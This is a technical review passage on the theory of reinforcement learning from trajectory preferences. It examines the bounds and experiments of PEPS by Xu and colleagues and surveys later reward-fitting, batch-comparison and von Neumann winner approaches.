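The lower bounds in the table are based on Dann and Brunskill's *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which studied learners that see rewards. Xu and colleagues call the translation to preferences straightforward and don't write it out. The comparison bound in Corollary 6 is H² times the lower bound, and the leading term of the step bound in Corollary 8 is HS times the lower bound.

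Xu and colleagues add that their H²SA/ε² comparisons equal the best known number of episodes for learning from rewards. This is true of the older results they had in mind, for which *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same leading term when only the total reward is limited to 1. But Zanette and Brunskill had already shown that in this case the regret of EULER, the algorithm inside PEPS, grows as √(SAK) over K episodes, with H only in a lower-order term. That corresponds to SA/ε² episodes, a better leading term than the one PEPS was supposed to match. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, have since removed H entirely for problems whose transition probabilities are the same at every step, with a bound of SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε episodes.

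One of the open questions in Singh's talk was whether preference-based learning can do the same. A bound of SA/ε² comparisons is impossible in general. A counterexample is a chain of H states, one per step, each with two actions whose rewards differ by a few times ε/H. An ε-optimal policy must choose the better action in most states. With a linear judge, a single choice changes the probability of a comparison's result by order ε/H, so about H²/ε² comparisons are necessary, even though each can provide information about all the choices at once. Here S = H and A = 2, so SA/ε² would be only 2H/ε². At least one of the two factors of H in Corollary 6 must therefore stay, unless the bound grows faster in S.

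Results on learners that receive one number per episode support the same conclusion. Ren and Xie (2026) proved in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning from a fixed dataset can take H⁴/ε² trajectories when total rewards range up to H, which is again H²/ε² on the scale used here. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives a lower bound of H²√(SAK) on the regret of a learner that receives only each episode's total reward.

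Corollary 8 requires the same number of episodes as the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, in both terms, once the two results use the same conventions. Xu and colleagues write that their rates depend less on H than those of Jin and colleagues, who need H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε episodes. The rates look lower because the paper's conventions hide factors of H, which a NeurIPS reviewer had questioned, whereas Jin and colleagues count the states at each step separately and let total rewards reach H.

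### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS on two small simulated problems. One is a 4×4 grid where the agent moves right or down from the upper left corner to the lower right. Three randomly chosen cells carry a reward of ⅓, and the highest possible total is ⅔. The other is an MDP with random transitions, 20 states and five steps. A program generated the preferences from the hidden rewards, without human participants. It used the Bradley-Terry model with the noise parameter c set to 0.001 (almost no errors) and 1 (very noisy on the grid).

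The experiments compared PEPS with two baselines. The first was DPS, by Novoseller and colleagues, in a version that infers rewards by Gaussian process regression. The second was EPMC, an older method that uses preferences to imitate a Q-function. Both baselines aim for low regret during training, so the experimenters ran them for a fixed number of episodes and then evaluated their current best policy. PEPS also ran with a fixed budget, using Beat-the-Mean as the bandit and Q-learning instead of EULER to save computing time.

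Over 32 repetitions, PEPS did better than both baselines overall. On the grid, it almost always found the optimal policy at c = 0.001, but the results of all three methods varied widely at c = 1. In the random MDP, it led by more than two standard deviations. EPMC hardly improved there as its budget grew. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPS and EPMC explore almost at random until they have a good estimate of the Q-function, whereas PEPS directs its exploration toward each state.

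These results provide little evidence about the bounds. The largest budget was eight episodes per non-terminal state, enough for about four comparisons in each state, or 60 in total on the grid. At c = 1, a trajectory that collects one more reward than another wins only 58% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 270 comparisons to identify the better of such a pair with 95% confidence.

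The same arithmetic explains why PEPS only matched the baselines in one test on the grid. That test used a linear judge, with a margin of 0.01 times the difference in reward. The largest possible margin on the grid was then below 0.007, so distinguishing even the best trajectory from the worst would have taken more than 40,000 comparisons. PEPS still beat the baselines in the random MDP, where rewards averaged 1 per step and the margins were therefore wider.

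The main comparison in the random MDP also falls outside the theory, because Assumption 1 can fail there. Xu and colleagues' description of the preferences at c = 1 as close to linear is accurate on the grid, but total rewards in the random MDP can differ by several units, and the logistic curve is nearly flat at differences that large. Xu and colleagues also searched over four settings for PEPS, with up to 108 combinations, but left DPS and EPMC at fixed or default values. PEPS may well explore better than DPS and EPMC, but some of its lead could come from this extra tuning.

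## How later theory learns from the same comparisons

The NeurIPS area chair recommended accepting the 2020 paper but considered its use of dueling bandits "methodologically flawed". The area chair argued that people compare trajectories so that the learner can learn about the reward function, and that this knowledge then constrains the values of policies. Xu and colleagues instead count each comparison as a vote for one of the two policies that produced the trajectories. The area chair also found Proposition 1 less interesting than the paper claims, because someone familiar with social choice theory, which studies voting, would expect cycles.

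The difference matters in an earlier example, where a steady policy always earns 0.501 and a gamble earns 0.75 two times in three and nothing otherwise. With a Bradley-Terry judge at c = 0.1, the gamble wins 62% of the duels, although its value is 0.001 lower. A learner that considers each trajectory separately can rank the two policies correctly using the same judge. The 0.75 trajectory beats the steady one 92.3% of the time, which the logistic curve converts back into a reward difference of 0.249. The trajectory that earns nothing wins 0.66% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of −0.501. The average difference is ⅔ × 0.249 − ⅓ × 0.501 = −0.001, so the gamble is slightly worse. Averaging the win probabilities, as duels do, gives a different result from converting them into rewards before averaging because the logistic curve is not linear.

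Most later theoretical papers fit a reward to the comparisons, as the area chair recommended. Some papers keep the duels but change what the judge compares, and others no longer assume a hidden reward.

### Fitting a reward

Pacchiano and colleagues describe each trajectory by d known features and assume its reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the judge's answers most probable. The features can describe the trajectory as a whole, so the reward need not be a sum over steps, and the best policy may have to remember earlier states.

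Their goal is low regret, the total value lost during training. In each round t the learner runs two policies, π_t and π′_t, and after T rounds its regret is

R_T = Σ_t [v* − ½(v(π_t) + v(π′_t))].

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bound is SHd√T if the learner knows the transition probabilities, and (√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH) if it does not. The formulas leave out a factor κ, the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible differences in reward. This factor is very large if the logistic curve is nearly flat at any of those differences. A regret of B√T also yields the kind of policy that Xu and colleagues wanted, because after B²/ε² rounds the average loss is ε, which is also the expected loss of a policy picked at random from those played.

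Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, reuse ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms by supplying them with reward labels. Their preference-to-reward interface first runs a random policy to obtain a reference trajectory τ₀, and it keeps a set of reward functions that fit the data so far. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory τ, there are two cases:

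- If all the remaining functions nearly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀), the interface returns that difference without consulting the judge.
- Otherwise the judge compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface inverts the link function to turn the win rate into a difference in reward. With a logistic link and c = 1, for example, a win rate of 73% becomes a difference of 1. The interface then discards the functions that fit the labels poorly.

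Every label is relative to τ₀, which shifts all total rewards by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

The learning algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in them. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward function is to learn, not on how long the algorithm trains. For a tabular problem with rewards of up to 1 per step, Wang and colleagues obtain bounds of H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons, where α is the smallest slope of the link. These comparisons are easier to interpret than those in PEPS, because the judge compares the immediate rewards of single state-action pairs. For comparisons of whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues use a method that is generally impractical to compute, because it searches over all policies and all plausible models at once.

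Wang and colleagues considered two simpler designs. If the learner consulted the judge about every episode, the human workload would grow with training. If it fitted a complete reward function in advance, it would first have to explore the whole problem, which is at least as hard as reinforcement learning. The interface avoids both problems, but it relies on repeated answers to the same question. One person would probably give the same answer each time, so independent answers would have to come from different people. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings of many trajectories.

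### What it costs to invert the link

A learner that inverts the link function has to know it, whereas PPS needs only the constant C₀. Wang and colleagues use an example with three final states to prove that this knowledge is necessary. State 1 beats state 2 in 70% of comparisons, state 2 beats state 3 in 80%, and state 1 beats state 3 in 90.3%. Rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 produce these percentages under a logistic link, but so do rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 under a piecewise linear link.

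Suppose one action leads to state 1 with probability 0.61 and to state 3 otherwise, while another always leads to state 2. The first action is worth −0.024 under the logistic link and 0.005 under the other link, so the best choice depends on the link. (The paper prints the two probabilities the wrong way round, which would make state 2 the better choice under both links.) The first action wins 50.5% of duels in either case. Assumption 1 resolves the ambiguity by excluding the logistic explanation, under which the worse action wins more duels.

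The link must also have a positive slope everywhere. An error-free judge violates this condition and, as in Proposition 1, reveals only the order of the rewards. A logistic link satisfies it, but its slope can be tiny when rewards differ widely. The number of comparisons grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope. This factor is about 26 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 5 × 10⁸ if they can differ by 10. A trajectory that is better than τ₀ by 10 loses only about one comparison in 22,000, so the judge's answers are barely different for one that is better by 11. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a bound could depend on the slope at the differences that actually occur instead of on α.

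Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the dependence on κ but don't remove it. Their regret bound is √(κd³T), compared with κd√T for the method of Pacchiano and colleagues as they restate it. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with κ instead of κ², but gains an extra factor of d. At a reward difference of 10, the factor from κ is about 22,000 instead of 5 × 10⁸.

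Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm is also easier to run than that of Pacchiano and colleagues, which explores by looking for the pair of policies whose difference is most uncertain. That search is computationally intractable even in tabular settings. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead add random noise to the fitted reward and pass it to any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The judge then compares a trajectory of the resulting policy with one from the previous policy. A second version collects many pairs of trajectories before consulting the judge and selects those expected to be most informative about the reward. In their experiments, this version performed about as well as the first with far fewer comparisons.

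### Larger problems and fixed datasets

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* extends reward fitting to problems with too many states to list. The learner chooses from given classes of reward functions and value functions. For total rewards between 0 and 1, the number of episodes grows as C·H³/ε², times a measure of the classes' size and a constant that depends on the judge's noise. Here C is the coverability, which is small when a single distribution over states and actions covers reasonably well what every policy visits. In a tabular problem, C is at most SA.

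The algorithm fits rewards and values together. Fitting the reward first can leave the learner stuck, because a wrong reward function may lead it only to places where it finds no evidence of the error. The paper also constructs two-step problems with known transitions where a learner that sees each step's reward needs about d²/ε² episodes, but one that sees only the total reward needs exponentially many in d. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that learning from preferences is not much harder than learning from rewards holds only if the rewards of whole trajectories have a sufficiently simple structure.

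Ren and Xie study a learner that has only a fixed dataset of comparisons. It evaluates policies pessimistically to avoid relying on behaviour that the data hardly cover. When total rewards range up to H, it needs about H⁴C′/ε² trajectories, the same leading rate as when it observes the total rewards as numbers. C′ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often the dataset's policy does. If the dataset's policy never visits a pair that the best policy visits, C′ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

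*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, addresses this by combining further exploration with an existing dataset, whose rater may be unreliable. Like DPS, its algorithm samples from probability distributions over rewards and transitions. The paper bounds the final policy's expected loss, averaged over the prior distribution.

### Comparing batches of trajectories

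Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, BSAD, also uses duels and works backwards through the steps, as PEPS does, but the judge sees two batches of M trajectories and picks the batch with the higher average reward. As M grows, each batch's average approaches the value of the policy that generated it, so the better policy wins most comparisons once M is large enough.

In their example, a risky action earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise slightly less than a safe action. With batches of size M, the risky action has the higher average if its batch contains at least one 10, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^M. This probability first exceeds one half at M = 7. Accordingly, in an experiment based on this example, BSAD settled on the wrong policy with batches of 2 and 4.

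Larger batches can also reduce the total data needed. At M = 7 the risky action wins only 52.2% of comparisons, so by Hoeffding's inequality it takes about 3,900 comparisons, or 55,000 trajectories, to identify the winner with 95% confidence. At M = 20 it wins 88%, and 13 comparisons, or 520 trajectories, are enough. Beyond a certain size, larger batches increase the total number of trajectories. In general, Zhang and colleagues require M to be of order D²/Δ², where D is the largest possible reward and Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other.

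With batches of this size, BSAD finds the exact optimal policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, in about

SA³H³D² log(1/δ) / (Δ²p²)

episodes. Here Δ and p refer to the state where the product of the value gap and the highest probability of reaching the state is smallest. The bound is useful when the best actions are clearly better and every state is easy to reach. A state that no policy reaches more than once in a thousand episodes can contribute a factor of a million, whereas PEPS can ignore such a state if mistakes there cost little. Setting δ = 1/T and then following the learned policy gives regret that grows only as log T.

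Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from human feedback is almost no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, but their judge never makes a mistake about a batch average, even in batches of dozens of trajectories. In the example, the judge has to weigh one large success against many slightly worse results, and so does much of the value estimation. Zhang and colleagues argue that people already assess language models by reading several responses, which is plausible for small batches. Their experiments used a three-state problem and a simulated judge, so they do not test whether people can judge batch averages.

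They also write that PEPS requires the stochastic triangle inequality, but only some of the bandits that it can use, such as Beat-the-Mean, do.

### Learning without a hidden reward

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) directly learn the probability that one trajectory beats another, without assuming that a reward explains it. They assume only that some policy beats or ties with every other policy. Wang and colleagues point out that this always holds when policies can be random, because a von Neumann winner, the unbeaten mixture defined earlier, is such a policy.

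Chen and colleagues' algorithm, PbOP, estimates the preference probabilities and the transitions by least squares. It keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats, given the remaining uncertainty, and runs the two about which it is most uncertain. Regret is the sum of the winner's margins over the policies played. For linear models with d_P transition parameters and d_T preference parameters, the regret after K episodes is at most about d_P√(HK) + d_T√K. This bound does not depend on the number of states and is within a factor of √H of the lower bound. However, PbOP has to search a huge set of policies that can depend on the whole history. Chen and colleagues call it computationally inefficient, and Wang and colleagues note that it is inefficient even for tabular problems.

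Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a two-player game. Each player controls and sees only its own copy of the MDP. The first player's payoff is the probability that its trajectory beats the second player's. At an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

This game is tractable if the judge looks only at the final state, as when someone inspects a kitchen after a robot has cleaned it. Against a fixed opponent, each final state has a fixed probability of winning, which serves as an ordinary reward. The opponent is also learning, so this reward changes between episodes, but algorithms for MDPs with arbitrarily changing rewards can handle that. When both players use such an algorithm, a tabular problem takes about S²AH³/ε² episodes and as many comparisons, and the computation is efficient. A computationally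 efficient version also exists for linear models, though its bound grows as 1/ε⁷.

Finding a von Neumann winner is therefore not exponentially hard when the judge compares only final states, although Xu and colleagues had feared it could be. The same framework covers judgements of whole trajectories if the state stores the history, but the number of states then grows exponentially with H. For this case, Wang and colleagues offer another optimistic search over models, which limits the number of episodes but not the computing time.

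### The 2020 list of future work

Xu and colleagues left four tasks for later: regret bounds, problems beyond the tabular case, an assumption that holds only approximately, and wider tests.

Regret bounds now exist for all three approaches. The bound of Chen and colleagues applies under Assumption 1 if that assumption extends to the policies that PbOP considers. The regret in value is then at most the regret in margins divided by C₀. Theory now covers much larger problems than tabular ones, but many of the algorithms need too much computation to run. The method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues can be run if a good reinforcement learning algorithm is available for the problem.

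The closest work on assumptions that hold only approximately is *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's win probabilities may differ from those of an ideal judge by a total of at most ω over all episodes. By giving less weight to uncertain comparisons, the algorithm achieves regret of about √(K/M) + ω, which matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 10, this is about 60. Pooling the answers as if they were unbiased can result in regret of ω√K, which is 1,000 in this example.

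The result helps little against a constant bias. A source that is always off by 0.05 has ω = 500 after 10,000 episodes, and the regret keeps growing in proportion to K. Shi and colleagues also define the best policy as the one that wins most often against the reference. That policy need not have the highest value. If the steady policy from the start of this section were the reference, the gamble would count as better.

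None of this covers small violations of Assumption 1 in PPS, but the PPS proof extends to them. Suppose each margin can fall short of the required one by up to η, and no other action beats the bandit's choice in any state by more than C₀ε/H + η. Each step then loses at most ε/H + 2η/C₀ in value, and the whole episode loses at most ε + 2Hη/C₀. For H = 10 and C₀ = 0.25, an η of 0.001 increases this bound by 0.08, but an η of 0.01 increases it by 0.8, which is most of the largest possible value. Over long episodes, the guarantee is therefore useful only if the violations are very small.

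Wider tests have mostly involved algorithms other than PEPS. Agnihotri and colleagues report that their algorithm outperformed existing methods on simulated tasks and image generation. Zhang and colleagues compared BSAD with a version of PEPS that uses batched comparisons, but only on their three-state problem. BSAD learned faster at every exploration length they tried.
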